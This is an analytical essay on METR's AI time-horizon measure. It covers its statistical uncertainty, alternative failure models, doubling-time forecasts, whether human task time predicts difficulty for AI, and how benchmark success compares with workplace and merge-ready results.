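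Models can be easier to compare than their wide intervals suggest, because they attempted the same tasks. The ranges for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, for example, overlap from 5.3 hours to more than 20. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite with unusually easy long tasks raises every model's horizon. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the published ranges don't show how much of the error the models share.

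Suppose two models' horizons have the same error σ on a logarithmic scale, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the difference between them is

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If two models' horizon estimates each have a standard error of σ, the standard error of their difference is 1.41σ when the errors are uncorrelated. It halves to 0.71σ if the correlation is 0.75, which is only an assumption. A better test of whether one model beats another would fit both models to the same random samples of tasks and record the ratio of their horizons for each sample. The objection that the intervals hide real differences is therefore correct, but Kwa describes the error in comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

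Counts of solved tasks are sometimes more informative than the horizon. Cotra reports that METR's data had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. These counts don't depend on a fitted curve, although the human time estimates still determine which tasks exceed eight hours.

### A constant risk of failure

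The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler account of why success falls with length. In Ord's model, an AI has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every hour. The 50% horizon is then a half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life of 27 hours, the risk of failure is about 2.5% per hour of human work. The 80% horizon is log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The two curves agree only at 27 hours.

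| Chance of success | Logistic curve (β = 0.6) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 2 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 20% | 134 hours | 63 hours |

For a task that takes a month of work (167 hours), the logistic curve gives a 17% chance of success, while assuming a constant failure rate gives 1.4%. Someone who can run an AI ten times and keep the best result would care far more about that difference than about the difference at 80% success.

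The curves also suggest different reasons for failure. Under a constant failure rate, long tasks are hard because there are more chances to make a fatal mistake. Checking the work every hour should help a lot, because each hour-long stage has a 97.5% chance of success and a person can have the AI redo a stage that went wrong. The logistic curve with these values implies that the risk falls as the work goes on, from about 4.7% per hour after the first hour to 1.6% after 27. The risk can fall this way without the agent becoming more careful, if the AI finds some tasks manageable at almost any length and others impossible. Failures then come early, and the tasks still going well after many hours are mostly ones that suit the AI. In that case, hourly checks would do little for a task that includes a stage the AI can't do at all.

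METR's data better fit a mixture of tasks with different failure rates. If GPT-5 had the same risk of failure per hour on every task, it would pass tasks of around two hours about half the time, and only a few percent of those tasks would show six passes or six failures in six attempts. About two-thirds of them did. A constant failure rate would also make the 50% horizon 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR's published ratios are between four and ten.

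However, part of that gap comes from faults in the measurement, because slips on easy tasks and noise in human times both lower the 80% horizon. METR also fitted a Weibull curve, which includes Ord's model as a special case but lets the risk of failure rise or fall during the task. It predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve. After the correction for noisy human times, the Weibull curve gave Opus 4.6 horizons of 6 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 14 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 5.5, down from about ten before the correction. That is much closer to the ratio a constant failure rate would produce, but still higher.

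Ord's explanation may still be right about single tasks, because the overall risk would also fall across a set of tasks if each had a constant failure rate but the rates differed between tasks. There is some evidence that recovery from mistakes matters, which we would expect if long tasks fail through accumulated errors. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 got stuck repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. o1's most common failure was giving up too early, with 16 cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, since o1's failures were on harder tasks.

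### How fast the horizon doubles

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons grew faster among later models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That rate multiplies the horizon by about ten each year, compared with 3.4 at the original rate.

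Press accounts of the November update understate this change. Newsroom America and Faisal both report that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, when it actually showed a doubling every seven months. Readers of those articles would think the pace had barely changed.

The speedup may be specific to the kind of work that METR tests. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures of AI capability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes it easier to train AI on them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the second version of WeirdML, the machine-learning benchmark, where models work without external tools. But it had only about a year of results from before the speedup, so it could easily have missed an acceleration there.

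The interval on the 207-day figure was about 19% either way, while single horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The main reason is that errors in measuring the horizons are shared across models. An unusually easy set of tasks, like a constant error in the human times, shifts the horizons of old and new models alike and leaves the slope unchanged. The data also span a long period, so an error in one horizon has less effect on the slope. Kwa notes that the slope comes out much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

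Neither advantage carries over fully to recent rates. The 2025 study included only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, and Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a trend based on those alone. METR's change of tasks is also a problem. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In November, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks. Taken at face value, that is 1.2 doublings in nine months, or one every 7.7 months. This is slower than the original trend and less than half as fast as the rate METR published with the 27-hour result.

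The most likely explanation is that the two levels are not comparable. Nine months at 3.6 months per doubling is a factor of 5.7, so a model on the new trend should have had a horizon of a little under 5 hours in February. METR's March note gives 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 after removing the public tasks and correcting for noisy human times. The 12-hour figure may have been too high. The new tasks may also be harder for AI than older tasks that take humans the same time.

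Cotra's forecasts show how misleading a single level can be. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at year's end was 24 hours. After the 12-hour result in February, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and suggested more than 100 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the first guess, though the new tasks make it an imperfect test.

### Dates for a month of work

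Kwa and colleagues chose to forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours. One reason is that new employees often start being useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does. In 2025, their central estimate was mid-2029.

The calculation needs only the current horizon h, the target H and the doubling time D:

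waiting time = D × log₂(H / h)

Increasing from 27 hours to 167 hours (a factor of 6.2) requires 2.6 doublings. Counting from November 2026, that takes about nine and a half months at the recent rate and a year and a half at the original rate. The table also includes the same 167-hour target at 80% reliability, starting from the 5.4 hours in the earlier example, and a target of one person-year, or 2,000 hours.

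| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% | 4.9 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 2,000 hours at 50% | 6.2 | October 2028 | July 2030 |

If the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, every date moves by 1.2 doubling times, or about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Switching between the two rates moves the person-year date by 21 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the one-month target by eight to 16 months, and forecasts that quote only one date usually leave out this delay.

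### Is 27 hours a work week?

Faisal's article took the phrase "about a work week" from a report in The Information on models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A work week is 40 hours, about 50% more than 27, but that difference is well within the uncertainty in the horizon. The phrase is acceptable as a rough description of how difficult the tasks are.

It is a worse description of what the AI will deliver. With a 27-hour horizon, the chance of success on a 40-hour task is 42% on the logistic curve and 36% with a constant failure rate. At METR's latest rate of growth, the horizon would reach 40 hours in about two months, in January 2027. If an 80% success rate is enough, the same AI can handle tasks of 5 to 9 hours, roughly one working day. A headline that included the success rate could read, "AI succeeds about half the time at checkable software tasks that take a skilled newcomer three to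 four days."

### What a horizon of months would mean

The formula gives a date for a horizon of any length, but it is less clear what a horizon of several months would mean. METR's original tasks are self-contained, and one person can do each alone. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and instructions that change along the way. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would require an AI to do as well as an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the entire job without feedback. METR's data could not settle this, because none of its tasks included a continuing exchange with a person. Two careful researchers could build different sets of month-long tasks and get very different trends.

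Task length becomes harder to interpret as tasks get longer, because longer tasks can often be split among people. Cotra observes that nobody can usefully split the debugging of one failing test, while an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better. A month-long software project divides well, and a team would normally finish it sooner than one person. Many long projects may therefore be collections of shorter tasks. Cotra suggests that a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception.

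If that is right, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would divide up the work and keep records, and others would do the pieces. A 27-hour figure would then understate what a well-organized group of agents could do. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. A METR colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, so that divisible work would not count as long.

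There is also an argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite. If an AI could do any task a skilled person can, however long the task, its success rate would never fall to 50%. The curve would then have no crossing point, and the horizon would have no finite value. Steady doubling never produces an infinite number, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must at some point come faster and faster.

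Small differences in that speedup have large effects. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take a total of 3.6 / 0.1, or 36 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. With a 5% reduction, they take 72 months, until November 2032, and with no reduction the horizon never becomes infinite. The difference between 5% and 10% would be almost impossible to detect in a few years of noisy horizon measurements, which is why the AI Futures Project's forecast can move by decades when one parameter changes.

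The argument also requires more than human-level performance as METR measures it, because an AI that exactly matched the success rates of METR's own baseliners would have a horizon of only about 1.5 hours. To have an infinite horizon, an AI would have to succeed more often than not on tasks of every length, including projects at which most people who try fail.

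## Checking whether human time predicts difficulty for AI

A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, which isn't guaranteed. When METR scrambled the file names in its search task, people took twice as long and o1 did better. In its March note, METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model, and counts this among the biggest uncertainties in its results.

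Anyone with a table of human times and AI results can check two requirements. AI success has to fall steeply enough as tasks get longer, and a given multiple of human time has to mean roughly the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. If the second fails, a tenfold rise in the time horizon could be a large advance or a trivial one, depending on where it starts.

### How steep is steep enough

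In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks and set a threshold for how steeply success must fall as human time increases. It uses the slope β, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall with each doubling of human time. On METR's own software tasks, β averages about 0.6, so each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by 1.82. METR considered the relationship too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful if more than half the models on a benchmark had a β below 0.25, where the odds of failure rise less than 1.28-fold per doubling.

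This cut-off is lenient. At a β of 0.25, the 80% horizon is 47 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. At a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is five times shorter.

Human time was a poor predictor of difficulty for AI on questions about videos. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video. To check whether long videos simply contained more irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of the video each answer depends on. The model's success rate fell by less than one percentage point with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the data were consistent with no fall at all.

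METR suspects that answering a question about a long video takes about as many steps as answering one about a short video. Video length is also a poor guide to human time, because a person can skip through the video. The result is therefore better evidence against predicting difficulty from substitutes for human time, such as video length, than against predicting it from human time itself.

Pay is another substitute for human time. METR was surprised that price and model success were not linked on SWE-Lancer, because the jobs seem similar to those in HCAST and SWE-bench Verified. It advises against calculating a "task value horizon" from such data, and would instead report the share of the total fees that a model earned or the percentage of jobs it completed. Timing people on the same jobs would help show whether fees are poor predictors of human time or whether human time poorly predicts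 difficulty for AI.

Human time can also predict difficulty on a benchmark for one generation of models but not the next. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the relationship looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo and weak for the much better Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best models did almost as well on questions that take people a long time as on quick ones, so there was no decline in accuracy from which to estimate a time horizon.

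### Horizons in other fields

Among the fields that METR compared in 2025, science questions, contest mathematics and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through menus, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months. Developers have long since replaced the models tested, but the spread is still a reason not to quote one horizon for "AI". In January 2026, METR reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

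The figure for computer use is less well supported than it looks. Many benchmark developers publish only an overall score for each model, and one score can't determine both a horizon and a slope. In those cases METR assumed that the slope, β, was 0.6, as on its own tasks, which meant assuming the relationship that needed testing. Suppose a model scores 5% on a set of two-minute tasks. Its horizon is 4 seconds if β is 0.6, but 0.03 seconds if β is 0.25. METR listed task-by-task results for computer use first among the data it wanted.

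Some of the gap may also have had little to do with task length. The paper on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

Even a horizon that works well in one field can mislead if someone applies it to others. Epoch AI describes Tamay Besiroglu's calculation of AI horizons on chess, which gives hours or days for systems of the early 1990s and decades for modern ones. Epoch AI cautions that the conversion from chess ratings to human time is speculative, but the example doesn't depend on the exact numbers, since a chess program from 1992 could only play chess.

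### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The second check is whether multiplying human time by a given factor adds the same difficulty everywhere. It got much less attention than the first until October 2026, when Drew Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a statistical method for analyzing exams that BRIDGE also uses to infer human times.

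If one student fails one question, a teacher can't tell whether the student is weak or the question is hard. With many students and many questions, the two can be separated. A question that only the best students answer must be hard, and a student who answers hard questions must be strong. Here the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. As in BRIDGE, the chance of success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, but one slope serves for every task:

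ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

Here p is the probability of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope that all the AIs share. With β = 1, an AI with an ability of 2 succeeds in 73% of attempts on a task of difficulty 1 and 27% on a task of difficulty 3. For an AI with an ability of 3, the rates are 88% and 50%.

Human time does not appear in this formula, so it becomes possible to ask how well time predicts difficulty. The analysis has three parts:

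1. Estimate each task's difficulty and each AI's ability from the passes and failures.
2. Draw a curve that converts human time into difficulty.
3. Find the human time at which an AI has an even chance of success. That is its 50% horizon.

METR's usual method assumes that the curve in the second step is a straight line when time is on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend but require that difficulty never falls as time rises. Their fuller version alternates between the first two steps until the estimates converge. It also allows for similar tasks sharing some of their difficulty, and for repeated attempts at one task tending to succeed or fail together.

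Human time predicts difficulty for AI well across the whole suite, but difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian plot each AI's chance of success against its release date for tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, with one line for each length. Most of the lines are well apart, but those for 4 minutes and 15 minutes almost coincide. An AI whose horizon rose from 4 minutes to 15 had therefore improved very little, although METR's chart shows this rise as almost two doublings.

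One possible reason for the flat stretch is that METR's baseliners spent time on instructions and on submitting answers, which lengthens a task of a few minutes without making it much harder for an AI. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The bent curve predicts better. Nguyen and Fithian hid about a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted their models to the rest, and predicted the hidden results. Both versions of their model were more accurate than METR's best version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those AIs' new horizon estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree on the strongest AIs, so accounting for the flat stretch changes the earlier part of the trend more than recent horizons.

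The relationship between human time and difficulty also matters for future measurements, because METR's older suite stops at 30 hours and a straight-line fit would not reveal whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate on longer tasks. If difficulty hardly rose between 40 and 400 hours, a small improvement in AI could raise the horizon tenfold, but if it rose sharply there, the horizon would seem to stall while AI kept improving.

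METR's published horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores better than they match Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons. Once rescaled, the ability scores account for 99.6% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the hours on its axis are wrong.

### Five questions about construct validity

Nguyen and Fithian turn their analysis into a checklist for any measure that expresses ability through an outside quantity, such as human time. A horizon has construct validity if the answers are favorable:

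1. Do the tasks represent real ones, so that an AI that solves them is capable in the sense people care about?
2. Do one number for difficulty and one for ability describe the results well, or would more numbers do much better?
3. Does human time have the same objective meaning for every task, does it capture the intended quality, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does human time predict which tasks AI will fail?
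5. Does the same increase in human time mean the same increase in difficulty along the whole scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume favorable answers to the first three questions and test only the last two. A favorable answer to the third is doubtful for METR's data because many of the human times are experts' guesses, and good results on the fourth and fifth questions would not remove that doubt.

Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also used item-response theory and concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model this variation. An AI might succeed 80% of the time on a typical one-hour task but do much worse on one-hour tasks as a whole, because some are far harder.

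The alternative curves METR tried in March gave longer 80% horizons rather than shorter ones. METR also fits its curve to both easy and hard tasks, which should already make the curve shallower where difficulty varies a lot. That makes a tenfold error hard to accept, but the 80% figures clearly depend heavily on the statistical model.

### Six thousand job tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to horizons outside software. The researchers, from MIT FutureTech, started with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalog of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and GPT-5 to write self-contained examples of about 150 words each. They then had 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, write answers of up to 700 words.

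People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. The study has 60,845 ratings, covering 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

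Success hardly depended on length. For answers that scored at least 7, the fitted line is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ T

where T is the human time. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds by only 0.27, which takes success from 60% to a little over 53%. Per doubling the fall is 0.08, about a third of METR's cut-off.

None of the 22 groups of occupations reaches the cut-off either. The steepest slope, for personal care, is 0.12 per doubling. In half the groups, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero, and for legal work the fitted line rises slightly, so a horizon would be meaningless.

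### What the fitted lines imply as horizons

The published equation omits the unit of T, but it has to be minutes. The median task takes 2.75 hours, or 165 minutes. With T = 165, the formula gives a success rate of 60%, which matches the overall result, while with T = 2.75 it gives 71%.

Setting the log-odds to zero gives log₁₀ T = 1.02 / 0.27 = 3.78, so the 50% horizon is about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. The 80% horizon requires log-odds of 1.386, and the same calculation gives about 3 seconds. The line for average quality is 0.57 − 0.26 log₁₀ T, which gives a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours.

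Of these three figures, only the 2.6 hours is well inside the range of the data. All but the shortest and longest 1% of tasks take between about 6 minutes and 120 hours. The 3 seconds is far below that range. The 100 hours is near the top of it, and only a tenth of the tasks take more than 25 hours.

The table compares the slopes. Its last column shows how many times longer the 50% horizon is than the 80% horizon.

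| Slope | Log-odds lost per doubling | Odds of failure multiply by | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, average | 0.6 | 1.82 | 5 |
| METR's cut-off | 0.25 | 1.28 | 47 |
| Mertens and colleagues, minimally sufficient work | 0.08 | 1.08 | 136,000 |

With a line this flat, small changes in the raters' standards produce large changes in the horizon. If the raters had accepted one more answer in every hundred, the 50% horizon would have risen by about 40%, compared with 5% on METR's average slope.

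Mertens and colleagues fit the leading models with a line that also rises with release date. It puts the 50% horizon of the best models of August 2025 at about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work, far outside the data. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that month. Most of this nearly 600-fold difference comes from trying to read a horizon off a nearly flat line.

### Waves, tides and projections

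The study's title refers to two ways AI could take over tasks. If the success curve is steep, an improvement takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, like a wave breaking over them. If the curve is flat, success rises gradually on tasks of every length at once, like a tide. Four doublings of the time horizon can take an AI's success rate on a given task from 23% to 77% on METR's average slope, and from 46% to 54% on the slope for job tasks.

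This is why doubling times can't be compared between the studies. Mertens and colleagues find that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest rate for software. In the same data, the failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. The contrast is greater for answers better than an average worker's, where task length doubled every 1.6 months but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. They describe progress at this higher standard as faster, which is true only of the doubling time. They rightly prefer success rates as a measure of pace.

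By that measure, the leading models improved on 1.5-hour tasks from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models gained about equally on short and long tasks, while larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, AI will succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks at the minimum standard by 2030, depending on task length. The ranges are 85% to 96% for average quality and 78% to 91% for superior quality. They call these projections an upper bound because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same rate. That now looks doubtful, because the newest models they tested date from August 2025 and Kinniment and colleagues have since measured faster progress on software tasks. The projections cover only work that someone can describe fully in a short prompt.

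### Why the curve is so flat

If task length has little to do with how hard office work is for AI, no improvement in method will produce a useful time horizon for it. If the ratings or the time estimates are inaccurate, a better study might find that difficulty rises more steeply with length.

Subject matter alone is unlikely to explain why METR's slope is steeper. In the MIT data, the slope for computer and mathematical occupations is 0.29 per tenfold increase in time, almost the same as for all occupations together. METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling equals about 2.0 per tenfold increase. Mertens and colleagues get 1.08 when they reanalyze METR's data, perhaps because they fit one curve to weak and strong models together, but even that is four times as steep as the result from their own study. They also fitted curves to individual models in that study, and few were much steeper than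 the overall curve.

Errors in the time estimates would flatten the curve, because some tasks labeled long would really be short. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and concluded that the typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to reduce a slope of 1.08 to 0.27, which they consider implausible. But their simulation treats the raters' estimates as exact and adds errors to them. If the estimates already contain these errors, the errors account for part of the observed spread in task lengths, and a rough calculation from that spread suggests a typical error of about 2.4-fold would be enough.

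That is not far above the typical error in METR's own guesses, which is about twofold. Twofold errors would mean a true slope of about 0.5 per tenfold, so they could explain a good part of the flatness, but not all of it.

Careless ratings would have a similar effect. If raters sometimes accepted bad answers and rejected good ones at random, the success rate would move toward 50% at every task length. Raters would have to be wrong more than a third of the time to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27. After checking for inattention and contradictory answers, the researchers discarded and replaced 43% of the data they first collected, so the remaining ratings are probably more accurate than that.

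Wrong ratings would shrink both the effect of task length and the yearly improvement in AI, whereas wrong time estimates would shrink only the effect of length. Both effects are small in the MIT data, so wrong time estimates can't be the only cause. The log-odds of success for leading models rose by 0.41 a year in that data, compared with roughly 1.8 a year on METR's tasks from 2024, given a β of 0.6 and the doubling time of about four months that METR reported for that period.

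The task format and the way people judged the tasks seem the most likely remaining causes. A rater who reads a 700-word answer to a 40-hour assignment can't test it, and may miss more mistakes in long assignments than in short ones. METR's programs, by contrast, can be stricter on long tasks, because if every part has to work, each extra part is another chance to fail. The 150-word limit could also matter, for the reason METR gave for video questions. A prompt of that length may require a similar number of steps whether the rater thinks the job would take an hour or a week.

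Mertens and colleagues favor a related explanation, that METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers while most office work does not. An experiment could separate these possibilities by having experienced engineers rate AI's work on METR's tasks from 1 to 9 without running it. If the curve flattened, the ratings would explain the difference; if it stayed steep, the tasks would.

### What to report when the relationship is weak

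The simplest replacement for a horizon is the success rate at a few stated task lengths. Based on the fitted line for the MIT study, models produced acceptable answers for about 65% of half-hour tasks, 57% of eight-hour tasks and 53% of 40-hour tasks. These rates show that success depends little on task length, whereas a "100-hour horizon" would lead readers to expect AI to handle nearly everything shorter. If the human times are unreliable, a plain percentage score is better still.

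Another option is to plot the ability score from item-response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian suggest when a horizon lacks construct validity. The score has no natural unit, but differences between scores have a concrete meaning if all tasks share the same slope. In that case, if one AI's ability is 1 higher than another's on the scale of the formula above, its odds of success are 2.7 times as high on every task.

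The Epoch Capabilities Index applies similar mathematics to whole benchmarks. It treats each benchmark as a single exam question with its own difficulty and slope, then finds the capability scores that best explain all the models' results. Because it doesn't use human times, it can combine benchmarks that can't be put on one scale of hours. Epoch AI uses a conventional scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, and a 20-point gap on it can't be converted into working time.

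Lewis argues that all such scales only rank models. The distances between scores depend on the assumption that every benchmark's success curve has the same S-shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores still give the order of the models but not the size of the gaps between them. Scores on the Epoch index correlate with simple ranks at about 0.97, so a chart of ranks looks much the same.

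Lewis also thinks that benchmark makers can make the pace of progress appear to change. They design new tests to separate the latest models, and since 2024 many new tests have emphasized the mathematics and step-by-step reasoning at which those models excel, so steady progress could look like acceleration. METR's time horizons may have had a similar problem at about the same time, when leading models had mastered its seconds-long tasks and further gains had to come from a different set of longer ones. If so, the 2024 speedup in both the Epoch index and METR's graph is weaker evidence that AI progress accelerated than it seems.

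In *how to game the metr plot*, shash42 (2025) suspected that time horizons add little information beyond the percentage score on METR's tasks. Lewis finds that each extra 6 percentage points on the suite corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady gains in the score appear as exponential growth in hours. Lewis suggests this may be because the time a person needs tends to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12) would be a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

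The argument refutes claims that one model is "twice as capable" as another, and it weakens claims of acceleration that rely on the shape of a single chart. It has much less force against predictions about particular tasks. If an AI's success rate on a fixed set of eight-hour tasks rises from 40% to 60%, it completes 50% more of them, whatever the right scale for capability is.

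## Comparing benchmark results with work done in practice

Applying a time horizon to a job assumes that the job resembles the test tasks, but most jobs differ from them in ways that make the work harder for AI. In 2026, AI companies began publishing how often their agents succeed at work that employees assign, which allows estimates of how large the difference is.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

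METR's tasks are self-contained. The instructions state the goal, the necessary files are provided, and usually nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In practice, an engineer who hears that a program is too slow may first have to find out which users care, whether a colleague is already replacing the program, and whether a faster version would be worth the effort. A benchmark would typically test only whether the agent can write the faster version.

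When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the model occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions on difficult tasks.

Scoring also limits which tasks get into a test. Naam argues that test makers need results they can mark mechanically as right or wrong, so they favor clear-cut tasks over the messier work that people do, even within computer science. Developers have the same need when they train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have explicitly targeted programming and mathematics for this reason. Models therefore get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

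A developer could even train for a particular test. METR published a description of every HCAST task, and *how to game the metr plot* estimates that only six tasks then in the suite took people two to four hours. Most of the six came from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software. Training a model on such contests could lengthen its horizon without making it better at much else. The post doesn't show that any developer did this.

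A benchmark can understate what an AI achieves with a little help. An agent in a test usually can't ask what an instruction means or revise its work after a review, while employees routinely do both.

### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure some of these differences by scoring each HCAST and machine-learning research task on 16 "messiness" factors, with one point for every factor that applied. For example, a task got a point if the situation changed by itself, another if a mistake was irreversible, and another if the agent had to coordinate with others in real time. Other factors were whether the agent had to look for information that nobody gave it and whether it had to work without being told how the result would be scored.

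The tasks averaged 3.2 points out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

METR separated the effect of messiness from that of length by comparing each task's success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. If the same effect held for messier work, going from 3.2 points to 9 would lower success by 47 percentage points, and an AI with a predicted 50% chance of success would almost always fail. The effect probably weakens at some point, but METR had no tasks messy enough to show where.

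METR also compared progress on its messier tasks with progress on its tidier ones. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar pace, with no sign of a plateau. This is good evidence that the trend in METR's graph isn't only a product of tidy tasks. It is weaker evidence about research or management, since even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with that work.

### Code that passes its tests

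Code can pass automated tests without being ready to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the projects. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to finish code that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task. Code that passed therefore saved at most about two-thirds of the developer's time, not counting the time to review it.

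For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR later asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 AI-written changes. Maintainers don't always agree, and these four would have accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests.

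The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. The result is a fair measure of AI's first drafts, but it probably understates what the agents could get accepted after a round of review. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

### OpenAI's success rates for delegated research

The most detailed data from a workplace are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without human help:

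| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. A single time horizon for "AI research" would hide this difference.

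OpenAI groups these tasks by how long it estimates a person would take, but it didn't time anyone doing them. An AI classifier examines records of the agents' work and judges whether they succeeded. OpenAI described this general approach in a September report, also titled *Research acceleration*, and updated the method for the November comparison. In September it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That probably favored checkable tasks, as benchmarks do, because it is easier to tell whether code runs than whether an analysis is misleading.

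Fortune (2026) misread the four-to-eight-hour band as the time the agents took.

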